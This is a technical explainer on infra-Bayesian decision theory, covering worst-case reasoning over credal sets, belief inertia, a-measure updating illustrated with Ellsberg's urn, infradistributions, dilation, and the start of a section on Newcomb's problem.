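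The new hypotheses describe environments that respond to the agent's actions. A partial hypothesis allows a set of environments, and the agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. Diffractor and Vanessa call the adversary that picks the worst environment "Murphy". Murphy knows the agent's policy but can only pick environments that the hypothesis allows. The agent will do better than this worst case if the real environment isn't hostile, so the calculation gives a lower bound on its expected utility.

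Different sets of environments can amount to the same hypothesis. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons and a light comes on. One set contains two environments, one where the light is always red and another where it is always green. Adding an environment where the left button gives red and the right button gives green makes no difference to an agent that doesn't randomise, because each button could already produce either colour. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore define a hypothesis by what it allows to happen under each policy. They call this a belief function, and later work calls it a law. Their full theory also attaches an extra number to each distribution for updating, but plain credal sets are enough to explain how the agent values its policies.

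### The value of a policy

The agent has two levels of uncertainty. It has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one. Each hypothesis i has a credal set Cᵢ of environments, and the agent assigns no probabilities within that set. If U is utility, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(π), where Lᵢ(π) = min { E_{μ,π}(U) : μ ∈ Cᵢ }.

For each policy π, the agent finds the worst expected utility under each hypothesis and averages these worst cases using the prior to get V(π). It then chooses the policy with the highest average. If every set has just one member, V(π) is the Bayesian expected utility, because there is nothing to minimise over. If there is only one hypothesis, the formula is the maximin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

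In the AXRP interview, Kosoy pointed out that one can also merge the hypotheses into a single credal set. The merged set contains every average, weighted by the prior, that can be formed by taking one member from each hypothesis's set. Because the members are chosen independently, the worst case in the merged set is the weighted average of the separate worst cases.

For example, suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.4, another puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, and each has weight 0.5. For a single toss, the merged set runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.45. An agent that did not weight the two hypotheses would have to allow every probability in either range, so the ticket would be worth only 0.2.

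### The guessing game

In the guessing game from the first section, a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.6. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every environment in which this is certain, whatever happens to the odd-numbered bits. In even rounds, a guess of 0 is sure to earn 1. In odd rounds, Murphy can make any guess wrong, so guessing guarantees nothing, while abstaining still earns 0.6. The agent therefore guesses 0 in even rounds and abstains in odd ones, for a guaranteed average of 0.8. No policy can guarantee more, because the odd bits might be fair coin tosses, in which case guessing them earns only 0.5 on average.

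A more specific hypothesis supports a better guarantee:

| What the hypothesis fixes | Best policy | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always abstain | 0.6 |
| Every even bit is 0 | Guess 0 in even rounds, abstain in odd ones | 0.8 |
| Every even bit is 0, and each odd bit has at least a 0.7 chance of being 1, whatever came before | Guess 0 in even rounds and 1 in odd ones | 0.85 |
| Every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1 | Guess 0 in even rounds and 1 in odd ones | 1 |

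An agent with several hypotheses can benefit from testing a more specific one, even if it gives that hypothesis little weight, as long as the game is long enough. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to "every even bit is 0" and 0.01 to "every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1". In odd rounds, it could always abstain, or it could test the second hypothesis by guessing 1 until a guess fails and abstaining from then on. If the game has N odd rounds, testing gains an extra 0.4N under the second hypothesis. Under the first, the worst Murphy can do is make the first guess fail, so the agent loses 0.6 once. Testing therefore changes the policy's value by 0.01 × 0.4N − 0.99 × 0.6, which is positive if there are at least 149 odd rounds.

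Worst-case reasoning also protects against Omega, who beat Bob the Bayesian by choosing questions that he would get wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives Bob an infra-Bayesian counterpart, Ingrid. Her credal set contains all the distributions that Bob might have held, including ones where Omega's choice of question depends on the true answers. Any betting plan has a negative expected payoff under some distribution in the set. Declining has an expected payoff of 0 under all of them, so she declines.

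### How much of the truth the agent needs

An infra-Bayesian guarantee requires only that the true environment belong to the credal set of some hypothesis with positive weight, whereas a Bayesian guarantee requires it to be identical to one of the hypotheses. If the true environment belongs to Cᵢ, then a policy's expected utility is at least Lᵢ(π), because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any of its members. Kosoy's main reason for using the worst case is that it gives this guarantee, which the best case would not.

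The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is therefore true even if the odd bits come from a process that no computer could reproduce, or from the opponent who foresees the agent's moves and who limited a Bayesian with two separate coins to 0.68. It is simple to state and check, however complex the environment is.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why a Bayesian couldn't just average over everything in the credal set. Kosoy answered that any such average makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. For instance, an average that treats the odd bits as fair tosses assigns probability 1 to about half of them being 1 in the long run. If the reward for abstaining were 0.45 instead of 0.6, an agent with this belief would guess in every odd round, and an opponent who foresaw its guesses could make them all wrong.

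Some hypothesis in the class must still be true, but an agent can always ensure this by including the hypothesis that anything may happen. That hypothesis guarantees only 0.6 in the guessing game, so the agent also needs more informative true hypotheses. Whether it has them depends on whether it has thought of the right regularities. Having a true hypothesis in the class also doesn't ensure that the agent learns to use it. For that, a single policy must do nearly as well under each hypothesis as the best policy for that hypothesis.

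A Bayesian agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses can sometimes learn a partial regularity even when none of its hypotheses describes the world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 post, discusses Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable sequence and gives simpler ones more weight. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that if all the even bits of a sequence are the same, this method comes to predict them correctly, even if the odd bits are uncomputable. According to the post, it is an open question whether a corresponding result holds when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable, so the 2011 result doesn't help an agent with limited computing power.

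### A mixture of Bayesian and frequentist ideas

Kosoy sees infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of Bayesian and frequentist statistics. Frequentists define the probability of an outcome as the limit of its frequency over many repetitions, but a frequency need not have a limit. In the coin sequence from the first section, whose runs double in length, the proportion of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Kosoy suggests replacing the missing limit with the convex hull of the values the frequency keeps returning to, which here is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3.

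Like frequentist methods, the theory aims for long-run guarantees that hold under each hypothesis separately. Like Bayesian methods, it has a prior and defines an optimal policy even where no such guarantee is possible. The trap from the first section, where the first step settles whether the agent earns 1 or 0 in every later round, illustrates the difference between these two standards. If the two possible environments are separate hypotheses with equal weight, either step is optimal and has a value of 0.5 per round, but each earns 0 in every later round under one of the hypotheses. If the agent instead has a single hypothesis, in which a coin toss decides which environment is real, both steps still have a value of 0.5, but neither has any regret because no policy does better under that hypothesis. A policy's regret therefore depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses, even though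 its value does not.

### Belief inertia

An agent that refuses to rule anything out may be unable to learn, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, considers an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. Some philosophers hold that an agent with no evidence should keep every probability from 0 to 1 for "all green". Suppose the agent does this, draws a green marble, and applies Bayes' rule to each probability separately. A probability p becomes p/(0.1 + 0.9p), so 0.5 rises to about 0.91. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the new probabilities again fill the whole range between them. The range would still be 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles in a row, with each replaced before the next draw. Excluding 0 and 1 from the set doesn't help. Each green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten,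 but for any number of draws, some member of the set started with odds low enough to cancel the effect.

The prior over hypotheses removes the problem in this case. Suppose "all green" and "one tenth green" are separate hypotheses with weight 0.5 each. A ticket that pays 1 if the next marble is green is worth 0.55 at first, and about 0.92 after one green marble. For the agent with the widest set, the ticket is worth 0.1 however many green marbles it sees. The two-hypothesis agent is an ordinary Bayesian in this example, and it learns because it starts with the definite weights that Rinard's opponents wanted to avoid.

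Inertia can also come from the method of updating. Suppose the agent will see ten draws and then earn 1 for correctly naming the urn's contents. Even an agent with the widest set can plan ahead to say "all green" if all ten marbles are green and "one tenth" otherwise. This plan is always right if the urn is all green and has a one in ten billion chance of failing if it isn't. But if the agent applies Bayes' rule to each member of its set after the draws, its range for "all green" is still 0 to 1, so it values either answer at 0 and no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

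Planning ahead isn't always enough. Suppose the agent may instead pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next marble is green. If only a tenth of the marbles are green, any plan that includes buying the ticket has a negative expected payoff, though a tiny one if the agent waits for a long run of green marbles. Refusing guarantees 0, so an agent using maximin over the widest set refuses forever. An agent with separate weighted hypotheses would buy after enough green draws. The theory therefore limits this inertia to what each hypothesis leaves open. An agent whose only hypothesis is "every even bit is 0" will abstain in odd rounds forever, even if every odd bit is 1.

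### Is worst-case reasoning paranoid?

Critics find it strange that the agent expects the worst from everything it can't predict. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* parodies a day in the agent's life. The agent has learned that hot stoves burn. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which confirms its belief that "everything in the environment that I don't have a model about is very bad". When the rain stops, it suspects that an evil deity is trying to trick it into touching the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket and celebrates by touching the stove, because none of its hypotheses accounts for so much good luck and it has no plan for this situation.

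A related worry is paralysis. A meteor might strike at any moment, and an agent that assumes one will sees no point in ordinary projects. Suppose working is worth 10 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye to loved ones is worth 2 without a meteor and 1 with one. If a single hypothesis allows both cases, the agent compares the worst-case values, 0 for working and 1 for saying goodbye, and chooses to say goodbye every day.

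Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn, not about everything it doesn't yet know. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a disaster, such as a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent can learn that limit and plan around it. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.95 to a hypothesis that rules out the meteor and 0.05 to one that allows it. Working is then worth 9.5 and saying goodbye 1.95. The agent would say goodbye only if the second hypothesis had a weight above 8/9. A hypothesis that predicts the same doom whatever the agent does adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice.

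This answers the charge of paralysis well, provided the agent has such hypotheses and gives them reasonable weights. But the agent can't learn a pattern that no hypothesis in its class describes, even if another agent would find the pattern obvious.

The parody also points to a problem that is almost the opposite of paranoia. A worst-case guarantee does not constrain what the agent does when things go better than the worst case. Suppose the agent loses 3 on each day of bad weather and 1 each time it touches the stove. Its only hypothesis gives the loss from touching the stove and does not describe the weather. Consider the policy "touch the stove on the day after good weather, and never otherwise". Murphy does most harm by making the weather bad every day, so the agent never touches the stove and loses 3 a day. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, so this absurd policy is optimal. If good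 and bad days alternate, the agent touches the stove every second day and loses an average of 2 a day, when it could have lost 1.5.

A hypothesis that accounts for the good weather solves this. If the agent knows that every second day is good, Murphy can no longer make every day bad, and the absurd policy guarantees clearly less than never touching the stove. The hypothesis doesn't have to describe the weather exactly. In the post's example, the weather is bad exactly on days whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1), which is about 61 per cent of days. The agent's policy is to touch the stove every day for as long as this pattern continues. A simple hypothesis might say only that every fourth day and every ninth day is good. Murphy could then make two thirds of the days bad, and the agent would lose 2 a day on average. But if Murphy followed the square-free pattern,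 the agent would lose about 1.8 a day from the weather and another 1 from the stove. Murphy would therefore choose the pattern, so an agent that takes this hypothesis seriously has to drop the policy.

Such examples support Kosoy's view that simple partial hypotheses can be enough in a complicated world, but they don't show which hypotheses an agent needs. One proposal is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. But according to the post, it isn't clear what period the average should cover. Runs of bad luck would eventually become long enough to break any limit on the average over a fixed number of days. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on how much the agent discounts the future, and the definition of learning doesn't allow hypotheses to depend on that.

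The choice of prior can also cause trouble. In an example from the post, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent accepts a small loss every round until the run begins. The promise turns out to be false, and a new message follows with an apology and another promise. Suppose the agent's prior gives substantial weight to hypotheses where such promises are kept, and very little to any other hypotheses that require messages. The agent reasons that Murphy would send bad observations instead of messages if he could, so something must be forcing him to send the messages, and the promise is probably true. It can go on accepting losses for a large part of its life. A Bayesian agent with a similar prior is misled in the same way. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might protect both agents, but the post leaves open whether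 it would.

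## Updating a set of beliefs without overturning earlier plans

An agent that fixed its whole policy in advance would never need to update its beliefs, because the policy would already cover every possible history. But there are usually far too many histories to plan for, so a practical agent has to reconsider as it goes. If a Bayesian agent's best plan is to take some action after a certain observation, that action still looks best once the agent has made the observation and applied Bayes' rule. This property is called dynamic consistency. A maximin agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set can lose it.

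### How conditioning reverses a preference

Ellsberg's urn shows the difficulty. A third of the balls are red, an unknown share x are blue, and the remaining 2/3 − x are green. A maximin agent plans to bet on "blue or green", which is worth 2/3, rather than on "red or green", which is worth 1/3 in the worst case.

Now someone draws a ball and, before the agent has to bet, announces that it is not green. The two bets are now bets on blue and on red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard rule is to condition every distribution in the set separately. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + x), which runs from 1/3 if there are no green balls to 1 if there are no blue ones. The chance of blue runs from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case value is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

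Both bets pay 1 if the ball is green, so an announcement of "green" would have left the agent indifferent. An announcement of "not green" makes it prefer the bet that includes red. It is odd, then, that the agent preferred the other bet before the announcement.

A trader can profit from the agent's change of mind. Suppose the agent holds a ticket on "red or green". It will pay 0.2 to exchange this for a ticket on "blue or green", since the new ticket is worth 2/3 to it and the old one 1/3. If it then learns that the ball is not green, it will pay another 0.2 to change back, since a ticket on red is now worth 1/3 and a ticket on blue is worth nothing. It ends up with its original ticket and has lost 0.4. If the ball is green, both tickets pay the same, and the agent has lost 0.2.

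An agent that foresees all this can refuse the first exchange, but then it keeps the ticket it considers worse. It would also pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing the announcement. Elga still objected to this behaviour in his erratum.

### Carrying the value of what did not happen

Conditioning each distribution separately discards how well it predicted the observation. An urn with no green balls makes "not green" certain, while an urn with no blue balls gives it a chance of only 1/3, but after conditioning the two urns count equally. Separate conditioning also discards what the agent would have won if the ball had been green. The urn with no blue balls is the worst one for a bet on blue, but the plan to bet on "blue or green" still wins there with probability 2/3, because two thirds of its balls are green.

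Restoring only the first of these doesn't help. If the agent deletes green from each distribution without rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one, red is still worth 1/3 and blue is still worth 0. The distributions that gave the observation a low probability then have the smallest totals, so they tend to determine the minimum, even though they should count for less.

To keep track of both, Kosoy and Appel replace each distribution with an a-measure (short for "affine measure"), a pair (m, b). The measure m assigns a nonnegative amount to each outcome, like a probability distribution, but the amounts needn't add up to one. The offset b is a number that is at least zero. The value of a payoff f under the pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(outcome) × f(outcome) over all outcomes.

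At the start, each m is an ordinary distribution and each b is 0. When the agent learns "not green", it deletes green from m without rescaling, and adds to b what it would have won on green. For each x, this gives

m = (1/3 on red, x on blue), b = 2/3 − x.

A bet on blue is now worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3, whatever x is. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which is 1/3 in the worst case. These are the values the two bets had before the announcement, so the agent keeps to its plan.

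### The update rule

In general, let A be the event that the agent observes, and let g be the payoff it would have received from each outcome outside A. Write 1_A for the function that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The "raw" update changes every a-measure in the set as follows:

(m, b) → (1_A m, b + m((1 − 1_A)g)).

The new measure keeps only the part of m inside A, and the new offset includes the value under m of everything outside A. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, g is the agent's return function, which scores complete histories, so the value of the branches that did not happen also depends on what the agent would have done in them.

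The same formula handles unclear observations if 1_A is replaced by a function that gives the probability of the observation given each outcome. Caprio and Gong also study partial information in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, but they start from a different method, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and extend it to sets of probabilities.

After the raw update, a sure payoff of 0 may be worth more than 0, and a sure payoff of 1 may not be worth exactly 1. The agent corrects this by shifting and rescaling all the values. Kosoy and Appel scale utility to lie between 0 and 1. Let [f, g] be the payoff that equals f inside A and g outside it, and let L be the lower expectation before the observation. The updated value of f is

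(L[f, g] − L[0, g]) / P, where P = L[1, g] − L[0, g].

P replaces the probability of A. It is the value the agent can guarantee if it gets the best possible payoff in A, minus the value it can guarantee if it gets the worst, with its payoffs outside A held fixed. P therefore measures how much is at stake in A as well as how likely A is.

Suppose green pays 1 in the urn example. A payoff of 1 on every colour is worth 1, and a payoff of 1 on green alone is worth 0 because there may be no green balls. P for "not green" is the difference, 1. If green pays 0 instead, a payoff of 1 on red and blue is worth only 1/3 because there may be no blue balls, and a payoff of 0 on every colour is worth 0, so P is 1/3. The table also includes the case where green pays 1/2.

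| Payoff on green | P for "not green" | Updated value of a bet on red | Updated value of a bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Dynamic consistency follows from the formula. Before the observation, the agent uses L[f, g] to rank plans that differ only inside A. The update subtracts the same number from each of these values and divides them all by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. If g also stays the same, updating on two events one after the other, in either order, gives the same result as a single update on both.

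The update fails if P is 0, because the formula divides by P. Suppose the agent sees that the ball is blue, and the other colours pay nothing. Since there may have been no blue balls, even a payoff of 1 on blue had a guaranteed value of 0, so P is 0. A Bayesian has the same problem after observing something that had probability zero.

### Updating several hypotheses at once

Kosoy and Appel prove that updating a mixture of weighted hypotheses amounts to updating each hypothesis separately and then changing the weights. If hypothesis i has prior weight wᵢ, and Pᵢ is the value of P under it, its new weight is

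wᵢPᵢ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …).

This is Bayes' rule with Pᵢ in place of a probability, and it reduces to the ordinary rule when each hypothesis is a single distribution μ. In that case, the value of [f, g] is the sum of a part from inside A and a part from outside it. The outside part is the same for every f, so it cancels in the formula for the updated value. This leaves the ordinary conditional expectation of f, and P is μ(A).

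For example, suppose the agent assigns weight 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn, with its unknown mixture of blue and green, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that there are 30 balls of each colour. Under the second hypothesis, the probability of "not green" is 2/3 whatever green pays. If green pays 1, P is 1 for Ellsberg's urn, and the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. A bet on blue is then worth 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6, and a bet on red is worth 0.4. If green pays 0, P is 1/3 for Ellsberg's urn, and its weight falls to 1/3.

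If nothing the agent does after A can improve the worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has P = 0 and drops out of the mixture.

### Infradistributions

Two different sets of a-measures can match in the value they give each payoff, as the urn example shows. After the announcement, if green pays 1, the set contains an a-measure for each x from 0 to 2/3. The a-measure with x = 2/3 puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on blue and has no offset. The others differ from it only in having some of the mass on blue moved to the offset. For payoffs between 0 and 1, this move never lowers the value, because a unit of mass on blue is worth at most 1 and a unit of offset is always worth 1. The a-measure with x = 2/3 therefore always gives the minimum, and removing the others leaves the value of every such payoff unchanged.

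Kosoy and Appel want sets that behave alike to count as the same state of belief, so they add to each set every point that doesn't change its behavior. They describe these additions with sa-measures ("signed affine measures"), which are pairs of a measure and an offset. The measure may be negative in places, but the offset must be at least as large as the total negative amount. An sa-measure never assigns a negative value to a payoff between 0 and 1, so adding one to a point can't lower the point's value.

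An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets these conditions:

- It is nonempty, closed and convex.
- It is upper complete, which means that adding an sa-measure to a member always gives another member.
- Its minimal points are all a-measures, with no negative parts. A minimal point is a member that one can't produce by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another member.
- Its lower expectation is uniformly continuous, so small changes in a payoff make only small changes in its value.
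- It is normalised, so a sure payoff of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1.

The minimal points determine all the lower expectations, and two infradistributions with different minimal points give different values to at least one payoff. One can therefore discard the signed members and work with a-measures alone, as software for these agents does. The signed members make the theory neater, partly by allowing a simple translation into a second form.

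In the second form, an infradistribution is a function h that takes each payoff f to its lower expectation. The function is monotone (raising a payoff never lowers its value) and concave (an average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values). Kosoy and Appel prove that every uniformly continuous function with these properties, and with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, comes from exactly one infradistribution. When h is linear, the infradistribution is an ordinary probability distribution.

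The case where green pays 1/2 shows how the two forms are connected. After the update, a payoff of r on red and s on blue is worth

h = r/2 + min(s, 1/2).

This function has two linear pieces, each corresponding to a minimal point. The piece r/2 + s corresponds to the point that puts 1/2 on red and 1 on blue with no offset, and r/2 + 1/2 corresponds to the point that puts 1/2 on red and nothing on blue with an offset of 1/2. In general, one can recover the infradistribution from h by taking every pair (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least h(f) for every payoff f. This is an instance of convex duality (or Legendre-Fenchel duality), which describes a concave function using all the linear functions with added constants that lie on or above it.

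The second form makes it easy to carry over other ideas from probability theory, though some of them change. For example, the product of two infradistributions can depend on their order, unlike the product of two ordinary distributions. Suppose an agent bets that a fair coin and a coin it knows nothing about will land the same way up. If the fair coin comes first, Murphy can see how it landed and set the other coin to the opposite side, so the bet is worth 0. If Murphy has to set the unknown coin first, the bet is worth 1/2.

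Credal sets correspond to infradistributions whose minimal points all have an offset of 0 and a total mass of 1. Kosoy and Appel call these "crisp". Updating a crisp infradistribution doesn't usually give another crisp one. For example, when green pays 1/2, a whole ticket on blue and half a ticket on blue are both worth 1/2 after the update, because any payoff on blue above 1/2 makes an urn with no blue balls the worst case. Under a credal set, half a ticket is worth half as much as a whole one, so the two could be equal only if both were worth nothing. But the bet on blue is worth as much as the bet on red, which is worth something, so no credal set could reproduce the agent's ranking.

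An agent that compares whole policies from the start can use plain credal sets, because it never has to represent its beliefs partway through carrying one out. Kosoy doubts that the update rule is essential to the theory's guarantees and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

### Beliefs that depend on the stakes

A drawback of the update rule is that an agent's updated beliefs depend on the utility of something that did not happen. Suppose two agents have the same credal set for the urn and hear the same announcement, but green would have paid 1 to one agent and 0 to the other. The first agent now bets exactly like a Bayesian who is certain that there were no green balls, and the second bets like one who is certain that there were no blue balls, although neither agent has learned any such thing. Hill objected that maximin blurs the division between beliefs and values,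 and this update rule blurs it further.

Any update rule that keeps both of Ellsberg's preferences must take account of what green would have paid, even after an announcement rules green out. Before the announcement, the agent prefers red to blue if green pays 0, and "blue or green" to "red or green" if green pays 1. After the announcement, both choices are between red and blue. A rule that ignores what green would have paid must rank red and blue the same way in both cases, so it overturns one of the two plans. This happens because the agent's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and anyone who accepts maximin has already accepted that violation.

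The updated beliefs are also harder to interpret. When beliefs form a credal set, the agent's guarantee depends on whether the set contains the true distribution. Kosoy suggests treating other infradistributions as fuzzy properties that the true distribution may have to varying degrees, with a guarantee that depends on the degree.

A simpler defence is that the agent loses no information by updating. Its original credal set and its record of observations don't depend on its utility function, and it could keep both and derive everything else from them. The updated infradistribution combines them with the agent's plan in a form suited to deciding what to do next, so it is useful to that agent but a poor forecast for anyone with different goals.

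### How other rules handle the urn

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* identifies two older rules with wide support. Full Bayesian updating conditions every distribution separately, which produces the reversal in the urn. The Dempster-Shafer rule applies to beliefs of a special mathematical form. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) gave axioms for the Dempster-Shafer rule, defined maximum likelihood rules for sets of probabilities, and proved that the two kinds of rule agree wherever both apply.

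Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and conditions them on it. In the urn it keeps only the distribution with no green balls, so blue is worth 2/3 and red 1/3. This matches the last row of the table, and the Dempster-Shafer rule is the infra-Bayesian rule with g fixed at 1. Dempster-Shafer updating preserves the agent's plan if green pays 1 but reverses it if green pays 0, whereas full Bayesian updating does the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a milder proposal as a possible cure for belief inertia, in which the agent drops only the distributions that made the observation extremely unlikely.

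Kosoy acknowledges that the 1993 paper already contains a rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, although the paper treats beliefs as rankings of acts and doesn't use a-measures. She thinks infra-Bayesianism is new mainly because it combines sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning theory.

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead kept full Bayesian updating but restricted the sets to which it applies. A set is "rectangular" if combining any member's probabilities for the next observation with conditional probabilities from any members, possibly a different one for each observation, always gives a member of the set. Murphy can then choose afresh at each step, and the worst case after an observation is also part of the worst case beforehand, so the agent has no reason to abandon its earlier plans.

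The set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. One member has no green balls, and another has no blue balls, so in that one any ball that isn't green must be red. A rectangular set that contains both must also contain an urn with only red balls, even though the agent knows that just a third of the balls are red. In the smallest such set, "blue or green" is worth 0 and "red or green" is worth 1/3. The agent therefore bets on "red or green" from the start and never changes its mind, but it no longer has Ellsberg's preference.

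Rectangular sets suit other problems better. In the guessing game, for example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" lets Murphy choose each odd bit independently of the others. Its set is therefore already rectangular, and the agent can safely condition each distribution separately.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, by the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, characterises dynamically consistent updating for a broad family of preferences that includes maximin. For sets of probabilities, their approach keeps ordinary distributions but lets the updated set depend on the agent's earlier plan. For example, an agent that chose "blue or green" could keep only the distribution with no green balls, under which blue remains the better bet. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the best plan remains best, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule preserves the whole ranking of plans that agree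 outside the observed event, which is why it needs offsets.

### Dilation

Separate conditioning has another strange effect, called dilation, in which an exact probability spreads into a wide range. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, the agent knows nothing about whether a proposition X is true. Someone who does know takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. They paint over the coin's original markings so that nobody can tell heads from tails. The coin lands with "X" facing up.

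Before the toss, the chance of heads was exactly 1/2. The side that says "X" is heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Since that side landed facing up, the chance of heads is now the chance that X is true, which the agent allows to be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" had landed facing up, the chance of heads would also have ranged from 0 to 1. White objects that if an agent knows its belief will range from 0 to 1 whichever side it sees, it should already have that belief.

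Defenders reply that the observation is relevant to anyone who doesn't give X a probability of exactly 1/2. For someone certain that X is true, seeing "X" proves that the coin landed heads, and for someone certain that X is false, it proves tails. People who disagreed about X would all start at 1/2 for heads and then reasonably disagree after seeing the coin, and the distributions in a credal set follow the same pattern. The two possible results also leave the agent with different sets of distributions, even though the range of probabilities for heads is the same in both.

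These replies make dilation less puzzling, but it can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 on heads. The ticket was worth 1/2 before the toss, but after separate conditioning it is worth 0 whichever side is up. The agent will sell it for 0.1 in either case, and would have paid not to look at the coin. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for a Bayesian.

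Offsets prevent the sale. Let q be the probability that X is true, and suppose the agent planned to keep the ticket whichever side came up. After it sees "X", the remaining measure is q/2 on heads and (1 − q)/2 on tails, and the offset is (1 − q)/2, the chance of winning after "not X". Before rescaling, keeping the ticket is worth q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q. Selling it for 0.1 is worth 0.05 + (1 − q)/2, which falls to 0.05 in the worst case, q = 1, so the agent keeps the ticket.

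More generally, a plan can always ignore an observation, so an agent that sticks to its best plan can't lower its guaranteed value by looking, as long as nobody else reacts to the fact that it looked. This answers Elga's remaining complaint about maximin.

### Should an agent keep to its plan?

A critic may still doubt that updating should preserve earlier plans. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent may be in either of two environments, and it assigns no probabilities to them. The first gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 after tails whatever the agent says, but after heads it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

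Always saying "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that came up has an expected payoff of 1 in the first but only 0.3 in the second, so maximin favours always saying "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Saying "heads" now pays 1 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while saying "tails" pays 0 and 1. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so the coin gives no evidence about which one is real, and "heads" has the better worst case. The infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails", because its offsets are 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. Its plan would have earned less in the second environment if the coin had landed tails, so it now chooses the answer that pays more there. The critic sees no reason why that possibility should still matter once the coin has landed heads.

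Kosoy answers that one could equally ask a Bayesian why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. An agent would want dynamic consistency if it could make its later selves act on its present judgement. Dynamic consistency also matters for learning, because the theory aims for guarantees about the agent's whole run of rewards as seen from the start, and an agent that abandons its plans halfway may not meet them. This is a good reason to build a dynamically consistent agent, though it won't persuade someone who thinks rational choice should depend only on what can still happen.

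Kosoy also recognises a case where an agent should trust its later judgement over its earlier one. An agent with limited computing power may run a calculation and discover something that its original beliefs already implied. Its beliefs about the outside world will then change in a way that the update rule doesn't allow. If the agent instead treats the results of its calculations as observations, and has beliefs about them from the start, the usual rule applies.

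## Environments that predict the agent: Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana construction

A predictor responds to what the agent would do as well as what it has done. In the guessing game, the agent could treat an opponent who foresaw its moves as another source of unknown bits, because assuming the worst about those bits still led to a good policy. This approach is no longer enough when an accurate prediction can also help the agent. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described predictors as a special case of the problem the theory was meant to solve, since the agent can't exactly model something that predicts it.

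### Belief functions

Kosoy and Appel turn to predictors in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the part of their 2020 sequence that moves from beliefs about a sequence of observations to beliefs about interaction. For a sequence that the agent only watches, one set of a-measures is enough. Once the agent acts, its policy affects which histories can occur, so each policy needs its own set. Formally, a belief function Θ assigns to every policy π a nonempty set Θ(π) of a-measures over the histories that are possible under π. If U is the utility function, the value of π is

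min { m(U) + b : (m, b) ∈ Θ(π) }.

An ordinary environment is the special case where each set contains a single probability distribution with an offset of 0.

The definition also covers partial policies, which specify the agent's actions only up to some point. The set for a partial policy has to agree with the sets for the full policies that extend it, much as a distribution over ten-bit strings determines a distribution over their first seven bits.

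One way to get a belief function is to take a set of environments and work out how each would behave under each policy. But the sets a belief function assigns to policies don't have to come from environments, so it can also describe beliefs about predictors.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains 1 and an opaque box that contains either 10 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, Omega, a perfect predictor, puts 10 in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise.

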